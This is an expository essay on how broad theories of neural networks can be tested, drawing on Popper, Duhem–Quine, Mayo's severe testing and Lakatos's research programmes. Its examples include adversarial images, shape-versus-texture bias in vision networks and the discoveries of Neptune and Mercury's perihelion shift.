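# Testing broad theories of how neural networks work: falsification, research programmes and normal science

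## What a broad theory of neural networks claims, and why it is hard to test

A neural network is a large set of simple units that send signals to one another through connections of varying strength. In a brain the units are nerve cells, and in the artificial networks that now recognise photographs, translate languages and write text, they are small calculations in a computer program. A broad theory of neural networks is a general claim about how a class of networks, biological or artificial, computes, represents or learns. Examples are the claims that the cortex works by computing prediction errors and that networks store features of their input as directions in the space of their units' activity. Scientists disagree about how evidence could count against such general claims, and a long-running argument about vision shows why this is difficult.

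ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, correctly labels a certain photograph of bananas. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, altered its pixels, none by more than 1% of the full range, and the network labelled the result an African crocodile. Other alterations of the same size turned the bananas into a baseball and a power drill. To a person, all of these pictures show bananas. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. If $f$ is the network and $i$ an image that it correctly labels $l$, then $i+\delta$ is an adversarial example when

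$$f(i+\delta) \neq l \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \epsilon,$$

so that the label changes although the alteration $\delta$, on some agreed measure of size, stays under a small limit $\epsilon$ (0.01 for the bananas). Engineers have worked on defences for more than a decade. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge networks to be nowhere near as robust as human vision.

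Adversarial images are a practical nuisance, but they also matter to neuroscience because many neuroscientists use such networks as models of how the brain recognises objects. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, count these images as dramatic evidence of "a profound difference" between the networks and human vision, and so as a reason to give up the theory. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, accept the observation but take it to show that current networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision robust, which tells modellers what to look for next. More examples of adversarial images will not settle whether the theory should be given up or improved.

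### The parts of a network

A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

$$y = g\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + b\Big).$$

Here the $x_j$ are the incoming signals, the $w_j$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant and $g$ is the nonlinear function. The ability to recognise a banana belongs to the whole collection of units rather than to any one of them. These collections are large. AlexNet, whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest started the current wave of work, has more than 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers.

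Designers usually arrange units in layers. In a feedforward network, signals travel one way, from the input through each layer to the output, while a recurrent network also has connections that run sideways or back. The pattern of permitted connections is the network's architecture. Designers have to restrict the connections because there are so many possible patterns. Doerig and colleagues count about 18 quintillion ways to wire just eight units, even if each connection is either present or absent.

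Training sets the weights, which the architecture leaves unspecified. It requires data (such as labelled photographs), an objective (a score of how far the outputs fall short of the target) and a learning rule (the procedure for changing the weights). The usual learning rule is backpropagation, which Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019) explain in a short primer for biologists. The program runs an example through the network and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network can classify photographs that were not in its training data.

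Some of this vocabulary also applies to brains. Neurons correspond roughly to units, synapses to weights, anatomy to architecture and a lifetime of seeing to training data. The other terms are harder to match. Nobody knows what objective the visual system serves, or whether it serves a single one, and Bowers and colleagues doubt that evolution shaped it to classify images at all. Backpropagation in its standard form is not biologically plausible, whereas biologists have directly observed Hebbian learning, a simpler rule that strengthens connections between cells that are active together. Cortical neurons also come in many shapes and fire in precisely timed spikes, while the units of most artificial networks differ only in their weights and constants. Anyone who compares a network with a brain therefore assumes that some of these differences don't matter.

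### What theories claim and what evidence there is

A broad theory may concern what a network computes, how it represents things, how it learns or how it is wired. One claim about computation is that our visual areas turn an image into a judgement about what object is present. One claim about representation is that each feature (a property of the input that the network represents internally) corresponds to a direction in the space of all the units' activity rather than to one dedicated unit. One claim about learning is that the cortex adjusts its synapses by some approximation to backpropagation. One claim about wiring is that recurrent connections help to recognise objects, so that a network with only one-way connections could not recognise them as brains do.

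These are worth keeping apart because a theory can be right about one and wrong about another. In an example from Doerig and colleagues, a unit's activity is multiplied by a constant and its outgoing connections are scaled down to match. The network's output stays exactly the same, but its internal activity changes and may match brain recordings better or worse. Even perfect agreement in behaviour therefore would not determine the internal activity.

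The banana argument began with behaviour, meaning the labels that people and networks give, but researchers can also record activity. *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (2018) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly through blood flow, to scan people looking at two sorts of altered picture. People easily recognised one sort, which the network AlexNet got wrong. The other sort looked like noise to people, but AlexNet recognised it. In the early visual areas of the brain, the similarity between the responses to altered and ordinary pictures largely followed what people perceived. In AlexNet, activity in the intermediate layers did not correspond to the network's own answers at all. This suggests that people and AlexNet differ in how they process pictures as well as in how they label them, though the result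 concerns one rather old network.

Wiring is a third source of evidence. Its most complete form is a connectome, a map of the connections between the neurons of a brain or brain region, but even coarse anatomy can count against a model. The visual system has many recurrent connections, so a purely feedforward network gets the wiring wrong however well it predicts anything else. The final source is intervention, in which an experimenter changes something and observes the effect. Modellers can delete a network's recurrent connections and see which abilities suffer. They have also used networks to design images that activate chosen neurons in an animal's brain more strongly than natural images do. This tests a causal prediction, whereas most recordings only yield correlations.

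### Where the blame for a failed prediction falls

The simplest account of refutation fits in three lines. Let $T$ be a theory and $O$ an observation that it predicts:

$$T \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg T.$$

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the asymmetry behind this argument. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) illustrates the asymmetry with ravens. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but a single white one disproves it.

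Ravens are an unusually easy case, because anyone can look at a raven. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a scientific theory hardly ever predicts anything by itself. It needs auxiliary hypotheses, the additional assumptions about instruments, conditions and intermediate causes without which no observable prediction follows. An astronomer who tests a theory of the planets also relies on a theory of the telescope. With the auxiliaries $A_1$ to $A_n$ written out, the argument becomes

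$$(T \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg T \vee \neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_n.$$

At least one claim in the set is false, but logic alone can't show which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine generalized the point, writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Saving a theory this way is sometimes reasonable. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet.

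In the dispute about vision, let $T$ be the claim that people recognise objects by the same kind of computation as a deep network that has learned to classify photographs. Let $O$ be the prediction that small alterations to a photograph that change the network's label also change people's. The prediction fails, but deriving $O$ from $T$ requires at least the following assumptions, and defenders of $T$ could attribute the failure to any of them.

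- $A_1$: the network in the test is a fair sample of its kind. Vision scientists still often use AlexNet, and Wichmann and Geirhos complain that better candidates exist on most measures, robustness to adversarial examples among them. A failure of AlexNet may be only that.

- $A_2$: its training data resemble what a person has seen. Data clearly matter. In experiments for *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a ResNet-50 came close to human performance on pictures with geometric patterns laid over them once it had trained on such pictures. People kept their lead all the same, and with fairly opaque patterns even the best models got about 13% of the images wrong that people got right.

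- $A_3$: its objective rewards the kind of robustness that human vision has. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on ordinary photographs, so engineers have tried adversarial training, which adds altered images to the lessons. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four networks with this training and generated 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of the networks to opposite labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures aimed at it, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is what a coin would do, whereas the majority view of other people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. These were not small alterations of photographs, so the networks did not fail at what they had trained for. The training had simply left their category boundaries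 elsewhere unlike ours.

- $A_4$: people and networks get an equivalent look at the picture. A feedforward network makes one pass, while a person can stare. Elsayed and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), managed to fool people who had only a brief view. Viewing time is unlikely to account for everything, since the earlier comparisons that *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reviews generally found systematic differences under both limited and unlimited viewing.

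- $A_5$: both answer the same question. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), asked people to guess which label a computer would give, and people guessed well above chance. As Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), they suggested that networks do capture what a thing looks like to us, and lack only the means to tell this from what it is. Bowers and colleagues reply that more careful behavioural experiments contradict the supposed agreement.

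- $A_6$: the alterations are aimed as well at people as at networks. They are not. An attacker can usually calculate how each pixel affects a network's output, and no such calculation is available for a person, whose answers also vary from one trial to the next. Perhaps people have hidden weak spots that nobody can find. Wichmann and Geirhos think this exceedingly unlikely but concede that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

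The hardest worry to dismiss is that the pictures were aimed at the original networks. Reznik and colleagues partly checked this by scoring 17 other robust networks, which the pictures had not targeted, on the same pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, well above the 50% expected by chance, so a good part of the original mismatch did come from the targeting. But two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, and targeting can't explain the remaining 14-point gap.

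Repairs to the auxiliaries have so far narrowed the gap without closing it, and Salvatore and colleagues offer a reason to think that the problem lies in $T$ itself. They consider the set of all images that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions this set has. For small images made up of 3,072 numbers, a standard network's set has about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of one class have about 10 by the same measure. A set with that many dimensions fills nearly the whole space of images, so almost any image is close to one that the network will confidently classify as a cat. Their explanation predicts that networks with lower-dimensional sets will be more robust. This held across 18 networks, but even the most robust network's sets had far more dimensions than natural images do. This is a more serious problem for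 $T$ than a poor choice of test network. A defender can still answer that some other objective would shrink the sets, but that is another auxiliary hypothesis to test.

One can also dispute what $T$ is. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, reply to Bowers and colleagues that networks are a language in which scientists express hypotheses about computation. On that view, an experiment can refute ResNet-50 as a model of vision, much as it can refute an equation, but refuting the language makes little sense. Critics may fairly ask what would persuade scientists to stop using the language.

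Philosophers of science have given three main answers to how evidence can count for or against such a theory. One is to rely on severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme over time, by whether the revisions made after failures go on to predict new facts. Thomas Kuhn described a science in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared paradigm (their common concepts, methods and model solutions) and question it only when the puzzle-solving stalls.

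## The case for tests that a theory could fail

Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the criterion that separates science from everything else. By this criterion, a theory is scientific if evidence could, in principle, refute it. He chose it because evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it, as the ravens illustrate. He concluded that scientists should try hard to refute their theories and provisionally keep the ones that survive.

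As Buchholz and Raidl explain, Popper thought that refuting a theory required a reproducible effect that contradicts it, rather than a single odd observation, although he never spelled out what counts as such an effect. Later versions of his view partly answer the Duhem–Quine problem by letting experimenters agree to treat some auxiliary hypotheses, such as the optics of a telescope, as background knowledge that they will not question for now. A refutation is then a decision by the scientific community to reject a theory, rather than a logical proof that the theory is false.

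Some theories are also easier to refute than others, and Popper thought scientists should test those first. Suppose one physicist claims that two quantities are related by a straight line, and another claims only that they are related by a straight line or a parabola. Some line fits any two measurements, so a third can refute the first claim. Refuting the second takes at least four measurements, because some line or parabola fits any three.

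Neural networks are near the far end of this scale. In one experiment that Bowers and colleagues cite, researchers trained standard networks on about a million pictures of random static, each with a label chosen at random from 1,000 categories, and the networks learned the labels. If a network can fit noise, we learn very little from its success in fitting the photographs it trained on.

New photographs are a better test because a network could get them wrong. The claim that a network will do well on them is therefore falsifiable, and many networks have passed this test. But it is much less clear what we can infer from their success about how they do it.

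### How much a passed test is worth

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo is stricter, and gives a claim credit only for passing severe tests. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, gives the minimum version: if the data agree with a claim, but the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in it, the data are poor evidence for it. For a simple test with two outcomes, the severity with which a claim $C$ passes is

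$$\text{severity} = P(\text{fail} \mid C \text{ is false}) = 1 - P(\text{pass} \mid C \text{ is false}).$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we claim that a network recognises objects by their shape, and the rival possibility is that it uses only texture, such as fur, feathers or bark. We first test the network on ordinary photographs. Elephants nearly always appear with elephant skin, so a texture-only network would pass this test 90% of the time, and the severity is $1 - 0.90 = 0.10$. We then use pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and count the shape as the right answer. A texture-only network would pass this test 5% of the time, so the severity is $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$.

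Repeating the first test probably wouldn't make up for its weakness, because the repetitions aren't independent. Texture correlates with shape in the next batch of photographs for the same reason it did in the last, so a texture-only network that passes once will probably go on passing. If the repetitions were independent, such a network would pass $n$ of them with probability $0.9^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 29$.

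The 0.95 measures how well the test guards against one way for $C$ to be false, not the probability that $C$ is true. Some other rival might pass easily. A severe test must also be one that a shape-using network would pass. If the pictures are so murky that every network fails, we learn nothing about shape from the failures.

### Why accuracy and benchmark fit are weak evidence

Three findings support the claim that deep networks are the best models of human object recognition. The networks classify photographs more accurately than any other model, and they best predict both which pictures people get wrong and recordings from the brain. In 2017, the final year of the annual contest on ImageNet (a collection of over a million labelled photographs), 29 of the 38 teams scored above 95%, which matches or beats people on the same pictures.

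Bowers and colleagues object that none of these findings comes from an experiment that tests which properties of the pictures the networks use. The pictures differ in category, size, colour, texture and orientation at once, and researchers average over the differences to get one number. Bowers and colleagues call this a prediction-based experiment. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one property of the picture and checks whether people and networks respond in the same way.

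Averaging can even hide the results of a controlled experiment. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match brains and behaviour, includes a study that compared photographs with line drawings and other altered pictures. That comparison could show how much a network depends on shape, but the ranking averages all the conditions together, which hides the differences between them.

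A digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly, although their mechanisms are entirely different. Neural networks can also produce the expected output by a different mechanism. In one study, researchers added a single pixel to each photograph that correlated with its category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel and ignored the rest of the photograph, even when a person could barely see the pixel. An accuracy test on pictures made the same way would have almost no chance of detecting this, and scores for predicting brain activity can mislead in the same way.

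Bowers and several of the same co-authors made the argument about severity explicit in a separate paper, *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023), which calls one model's advantage over another in predicting data "wholly insufficient even as the weakest evidentiary standard". This seems right for claims about mechanism, but it is too harsh if it means that prediction counts for nothing, since a model of vision that can't recognise anything also has a problem. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, argue that a model should explain, predict and work from actual images, and that researchers should not favour one of these at the expense of the others.

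### Experiments in which networks departed from human vision

Robert Geirhos and his co-workers made the picture of a cat with elephant skin in 2019, along with many others that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. People mostly classify such pictures by shape. A network trained on natural photographs classified the cat picture as an elephant with 63.9% confidence. Its top three answers accounted for 99.9% of its confidence, and "cat" was not among them.

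Modellers found that different training or a different architecture could make networks rely more on shape. A follow-up experiment tested this fix on new, artificial objects that could be classified either by shape or by another clue, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape, and could not learn to use some of the other clues at all. The networks relied more on the other clues. This included a ResNet-50 already trained to favour shape, even when the experimenters froze 49 of its 50 layers before training it on the new objects.

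The original reading of the texture test is now in doubt. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test is flawed because it forces a choice between conflicting shape and texture cues. A network that chooses texture may still use shape a good deal. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much the performance of people and networks dropped. Convolutional networks, the older standard type that scans a picture with small filters, depended mainly on local shape. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture, which suggests that a network's reliance on each cue depends heavily on the subject matter of its training images.

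People, however, rely on an object's overall form rather than its local shape. In 2018 Nicholas Baker and his co-workers altered silhouettes, which have no texture inside, in two ways. Jittering the outline of a camel, for example, destroys the small curves but leaves the overall form. Cutting the silhouette into parts and rearranging them keeps many of the small curves but destroys the overall form. Networks did worse with the jittered outlines, and people did worse with the rearranged parts.

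This experiment shows that a test's severity depends on the rival theory. A network that uses only local shape might pass the cat-and-elephant test 80% of the time (another invented number), because the image keeps local features such as the outline of the cat's ear. The test's severity against that rival would then be only 0.20, compared with 0.95 against texture. Baker's silhouettes distinguish networks that use local shape from those that use global shape.

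Newer evidence on global shape somewhat favours the networks. Burgert and colleagues find that reliance on local shape drops substantially with modern training and in newer architectures such as ConvNeXt (an updated convolutional network) and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can relate each patch to every other. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports that models trained without labels develop something like Gestalt organization, the human tendency to see a whole rather than its pieces. So the 2018 result probably no longer describes the best models, though neither study repeats Baker's experiment.

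The next experiment is about how an object's parts fit together. People learned to identify simple objects made of connected lines, then saw two kinds of variant. In the first, a single line had moved, for example from above its neighbour to below it, but almost all the pixels stayed the same. In the second, more pixels changed but the lines kept the same relations to each other. People often mistook the second kind for the original, but rarely the first. Networks treated both kinds as the original, even after explicit training on such relations.

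It is unclear whether models from 2025 and 2026 would still fail. The nearest evidence comes from *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), which tested models that take in pictures and answer in words. The battery combined clinical tests with 22 psychological ones, including a small set on the relations between parts. The models had deficits in so many areas that newer training had probably not fixed everything by early 2025. But these results don't establish whether the models would fail this particular task, and they are even weaker evidence about models released since.

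Uncrowding is a stranger effect. A person looks at two vertical lines, one above the other, and judges whether the top one is shifted to the left or right. Drawing a square around the lines makes this much harder. Adding a row of further squares makes it easy again, apparently because the squares form a group that the lines stand apart from. Standard networks did not show the effect. LAMINART, a model that Stephen Grossberg and colleagues designed to explain grouping, reproduces part of the effect, so in this case a rival theory did better. Whether current vision models show uncrowding is an open question.

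The last example is the task of judging whether two shapes are the same or different. Some networks had seemed able to do this, but their test pictures closely resembled their training pictures. Guillermo Puebla and Bowers (2022) made nine sets of pictures in different styles, such as irregular outlines, lines and arrows. Networks that learned the task on one set failed on most of the others. Some failed even after training on every set except the one used in the test, as did a network designed for reasoning about relations. People need no training on any of the sets. Here too, it is uncertain how models from 2025 and 2026 would perform.

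Newer work disputes one of the five failures and weakens another, and the other three lack an up-to-date answer. Wichmann and colleagues expected something like this when they wrote that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue instead that networks' strategies differ more from people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate. Both views can be right about different tests, because a larger network may get better at using shape and still pick up clues that no person would use.

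### Better tests, and who wants them

A severe test of this kind depends on auxiliary hypotheses about the comparison, and some newer experiments try to make sure in advance that these hold. *LAION-C* (2025) compares people and networks on distorted pictures. Its 19 participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes, so that their task resembled the networks'. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* went further by showing 32 people three images at once for 800 milliseconds and asking which was the most different, without feedback that might have taught them the answer.

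Tests now cover a wider range of models too. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares people with 1,038 models from 13 architecture families, trained on anywhere from a few hundred to more than 5 billion images. If models across such a collection fail in the same way, the failure is hard to blame on an unlucky choice of network.

Researchers have also begun to run controlled studies of visual illusions, which Bowers and colleagues listed as a neglected area. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) studies networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. The experimenters shuffled the illusions' pixels to test whether their arrangement mattered or only their values. They also tested untrained networks, to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, and random images, to check that the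 measurement didn't produce the effect by itself. These controls are useful because each addresses a specific rival explanation. For brightness illusions, however, the experimenters compared the networks with FLODOG, an established computer model of human brightness perception, so the comparison with people was indirect.

Researchers who want to run such tests can use *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox of image sets and code for 30 psychological findings. Bowers, a member of the team, says in a comment on Mayo's post that reviewers for leading machine-learning conferences have rejected the toolbox three times. One reviewer complained that it was unclear how the results would help anyone improve a network.

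*On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* directs much of its criticism at peer review. It argues that reviewers and editors treat a demonstrated difference between networks and people as a "negative result" and ask for a "solution", meaning a model that does resemble people. Mayo thinks "negative" is the wrong word and suggests "falsifying results" instead. In statistics, a null result usually means that the experiment failed to detect an effect. When a network ignores relations that people attend to, the experiment has detected a difference that contradicts the claim of similarity.

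Mayo adds that adjusting the network until its answers match ours would not restore the claim that it works as we do. If the designers keep changing a network until it passes a test, it will pass whether or not it has acquired the human mechanism. This makes $P(\text{pass} \mid C \text{ is false})$ close to 1 and the severity close to 0, so the adjusted network needs a new test.

She also asked whether the field has changed, and Bowers replied that there has been some progress "but in my view, not much". As an example of progress, he mentions a Brain-Score competition whose organizers invited tests that make models fail. His main example of the lack of progress is Centaur, a model of human behaviour that appeared in *Nature* and predicted held-out data better than cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and colleagues changed the materials, Centaur often recalled 256 digits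 correctly, whereas people can repeat back about seven from memory. It also produced accurate responses with a reaction time of one millisecond, or any other time they requested.

*Nature* declined to publish Bowers's critique. In the reply he quotes, the editor wrote that Centaur's makers had acknowledged it is not a theory and that nobody should expect it to hold in extreme situations. *eLife* objected that the criticism rested on one result, which different training might change. Bowers is describing his own rejections, so his account may be one-sided. *eLife*'s objection has some force against a claim about all models of this type, because the next one may have a human-sized memory, but it has none against a claim about Centaur itself.

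Some machine-learning researchers have asked for the same discipline in their own field. In December 2022, Blaas, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues held a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better: Understanding Deep Learning Through Empirical Falsification*. They asked contributors to state a hypothesis about deep learning and then try to refute it by experiment. They argued that networks are probably too complex to understand by theory alone, and that the field undervalues careful experiments that neither prove a theorem nor introduce a new method. They quoted Popper's remark that "Confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions". Bowers gave the first invited talk.

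One contribution, presented by Simran Kaur, tested a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data. The training error can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error at that setting. According to the explanation, networks generalize well if training leaves them in a broad, flat valley rather than a narrow one. A common measure of sharpness is $\lambda_{\max}$, the greatest curvature of the landscape where training stops. If flatness causes good generalization, changing $\lambda_{\max}$ should change performance on new data.

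The experimenters found several ways to change flatness and generalization independently or in opposite directions. Raising the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and the batch size (the number of examples behind each change) together changed $\lambda_{\max}$ but not generalization. Very heavy use of dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the valley flatter and generalization worse. Batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, improved generalization without reliably making the valley flatter. The experimenters concluded only that $\lambda_{\max}$ has limited power to explain generalization. A defender could propose a better measure of flatness, but several predictions of the simple version of the hypothesis failed. Researchers who try to explain the inner workings of trained networks have since begun to demand refutable claims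 too.

### Whether young theories need shelter

Many scientists think this standard is too strict for a young field. Neuroscience has few established theories, and if neuroscientists drop every idea that can't yet face a severe test, they may drop the good ones. The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?* reproduces a week-long online debate about this among the researchers David Barack, Cian O'Donnell, Stephanie Palmer and Grace Lindsay, who moderated.

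O'Donnell argued for sheltering untestable theories because they can still be useful if they inspire experiments whose data lead to testable ones. A favourite example was the free energy principle, which says that the brain maintains a model of the world that balances accuracy against complexity. To predict how a person will move an arm or what a given neuron will do, a researcher has to add a detailed model to the principle, which involves many choices. One worry in the discussion was that these choices leave enough freedom to describe almost any behaviour as optimal. In Mayo's terms, the principle would then pass its tests whether it was true or false.

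Barack's reply is also the best one for a falsificationist. He did not mind an untestable theory "so long as it is joined to a part that makes testable empirical predictions". On this view, the general idea can be protected from refutation while researchers test the specific models they build from it. By the end, the group preferred to call such ideas frameworks rather than theories, and wondered whether they had any example of an unfalsifiable theory left. The change is partly a matter of words, but in practice it means that data that fit one model built within a framework are not yet evidence for the framework.

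Palmer's own experience shows how the extra work can help. She and her colleagues had calculated the maximum information that cells in the retina could carry about the future, and found that real cells came close to this limit. Reviewers were hostile, and she took their complaint to be that the result might follow from what textbooks already say about these cells. So she fitted the textbook model, in which a cell filters its input and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, to the same stimuli. The model fell short of the limit, and the paper then had a much easier time in review. The theory had matched the data from the start, but the paper had lacked evidence that the obvious rival would fail.

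Vision scientists have raised the shelter objection against Bowers and colleagues. Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, write that an incomplete science produces imperfect models, and they do not want to exchange networks that can recognise objects for toy models that do well on a checklist. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive assessment methods are key to progress in deep learning*, agrees that the networks and the usual ways of assessing them have deficits, but thinks it is too early to compare the networks with psychological data in fine detail. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) regard the failures as helpful for progress and no reason to abandon the models. Golan and colleagues' view of networks as a language for hypotheses would protect the whole framework.

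In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want scientists to abandon networks as a modelling framework. They object to strong claims about particular networks. CORnet-S, for instance, had a high Brain-Score, and its makers called it the current best model of the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects. In a later test, it classified largely by texture. The field's youth does not seem a good reason to shield such a claim from severe tests, since a field too immature for those tests is also too immature for claims about which model is best.

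They also think failures of this kind are more useful than low benchmark scores. If a network confuses "above" with "below", the modeller has a specific defect to work on. If it only scores low, it might need other data, other connections or another learning rule, and the modeller can't tell which from how low the score is.

Lindsay asked the group how scientists can decide in advance which of two untestable theories is more likely to inspire good experiments. Palmer suggested preferring the one that accounts for a wider range of known phenomena. Severe testing can't help with this choice because it applies only once a theory has produced a claim that could fail, and by then researchers may have spent years on the theory.

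## The case for judging research programmes over time

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed judging such years of work as a whole. In his view, scientists work within a research programme, a series of theories with the same basic assumptions, and rarely test a single theory and then keep it or drop it. A failed prediction usually leads them to the next theory in the series. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its later theories lead to discoveries or only patch up the earlier ones.

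Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology*, list four components of a programme, which Newton's astronomy illustrates. The hard core is the assumptions that the programme's members hold fixed, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. The protective belt is the auxiliary hypotheses that members may revise, such as the number of planets and their masses. The negative heuristic is a rule against blaming the hard core when a prediction fails. The positive heuristic is a plan for developing the belt. Newton first worked out the path of one point-like planet around a fixed sun, and then allowed for the planet's pull on the sun, the planet's size and the pull of other planets. He knew that the early versions were false, so he moved on without waiting for an observation to refute them.

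Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, explains that Lakatos distinguished two kinds of progress. A revision is theoretical progress if the new theory explains more than the old one and predicts something new. It is also empirical progress if observers then confirm at least some of the new predictions. A programme is progressive if its revisions consistently make theoretical progress and occasionally make empirical progress. It is degenerating if its revisions only accommodate failures.

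### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Some wondered whether Newton's law of gravity held so far from the sun, but Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept the law and revised the protective belt by assuming that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Each calculated where that planet had to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin searched near Le Verrier's position and found Neptune within one degree of it. The revision was theoretical progress once it predicted the planet's position, and Galle's observation made it empirical progress as well.

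Mercury also departed from Newtonian predictions. The point at which it comes closest to the sun advances about 43 arcseconds a century (a little over a hundredth of a degree) faster than Newtonian calculations allow. Le Verrier tried the same repair and proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which astronomers called Vulcan. This too was theoretical progress, because it gave astronomers something new to look for. Over the following decades a few observers reported seeing Vulcan, but none of the sightings held up. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the hard core itself, by raising the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016, but the Moon's motion later ruled this out. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra 43 arcseconds from general relativity without adjusting any parameter to fit.

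When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, nobody could have told by logic alone that the search would end differently from the one for Neptune. Both times, he kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet to explain an anomalous orbit. If astronomers had strictly followed a rule to drop a theory after a failed prediction, they would have abandoned Newton's laws shortly before the discovery of Neptune, one of the laws' greatest successes. A strict rule never to blame the theory's core would have kept them looking for Vulcan. Lakatos concluded that there is no "instant rationality" in such matters and that one can be sure only in hindsight.

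The Mercury example also complicates the idea of a new fact, because astronomers had known about the 43 arcseconds for decades before Einstein explained them. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a known fact can count as new for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. His proposal matters for theories of the brain because much of the data is older than the models.

### Why sparing the core can be rational

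The philosopher Jon Dorling showed in 1979 that following the negative heuristic need not be stubborn, though it can look that way. He approached Duhem's problem by assigning probabilities to the core and the auxiliary hypothesis, then using Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence) to calculate how a failed prediction changes each one.

Suppose scientists give the core $T$ a probability of 0.9 and an auxiliary hypothesis $A$ a probability of 0.6, and that the two are independent. A result $E$ is impossible if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise. Experimenters then observe $E$.

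| Combination | Probability before | Probability of $E$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ true, $A$ true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| $T$ true, $A$ false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| $T$ false, $A$ true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| $T$ false, $A$ false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.23, the overall probability of $E$. Dividing by it gives the new probabilities:

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{0.18}{0.23} \approx 0.78, \qquad P(A \mid E) = \frac{0.03}{0.23} \approx 0.13.$$

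The result refutes the combination of $T$ and $A$, but it lowers confidence in $A$ far more than in $T$. This is because the scientists trusted $T$ more to begin with, so nobody had to decide to protect it. Dorling's own example was the Moon, whose motion was speeding up more than Newtonian calculations could explain. Astronomers reasonably kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that tidal friction was too small to matter.

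Other starting values give other verdicts. If $T$ starts at 0.6 and $A$ at 0.9, the numbers trade places and $T$ ends at 0.13. If both start at 0.75, both fall to 0.43. There is a simple rule behind this. If $T$ is true, $E$ can occur only if $A$ is false, so with $a$ as the starting probability of $A$,

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\neg T \mid E)} = (1-a)\,\frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}.$$

Each failure thus multiplies the odds on the core by $1-a$. In the first example, the odds fell from 9 to 1 to 3.6 to 1. If the experimenters had checked $A$ carefully enough to give it a probability of 0.95, the odds would have fallen to 0.45 to 1 and the probability of $T$ to 0.31. The controls in a severe test are meant to make the auxiliary hypotheses so probable that a failure counts mainly against the theory.

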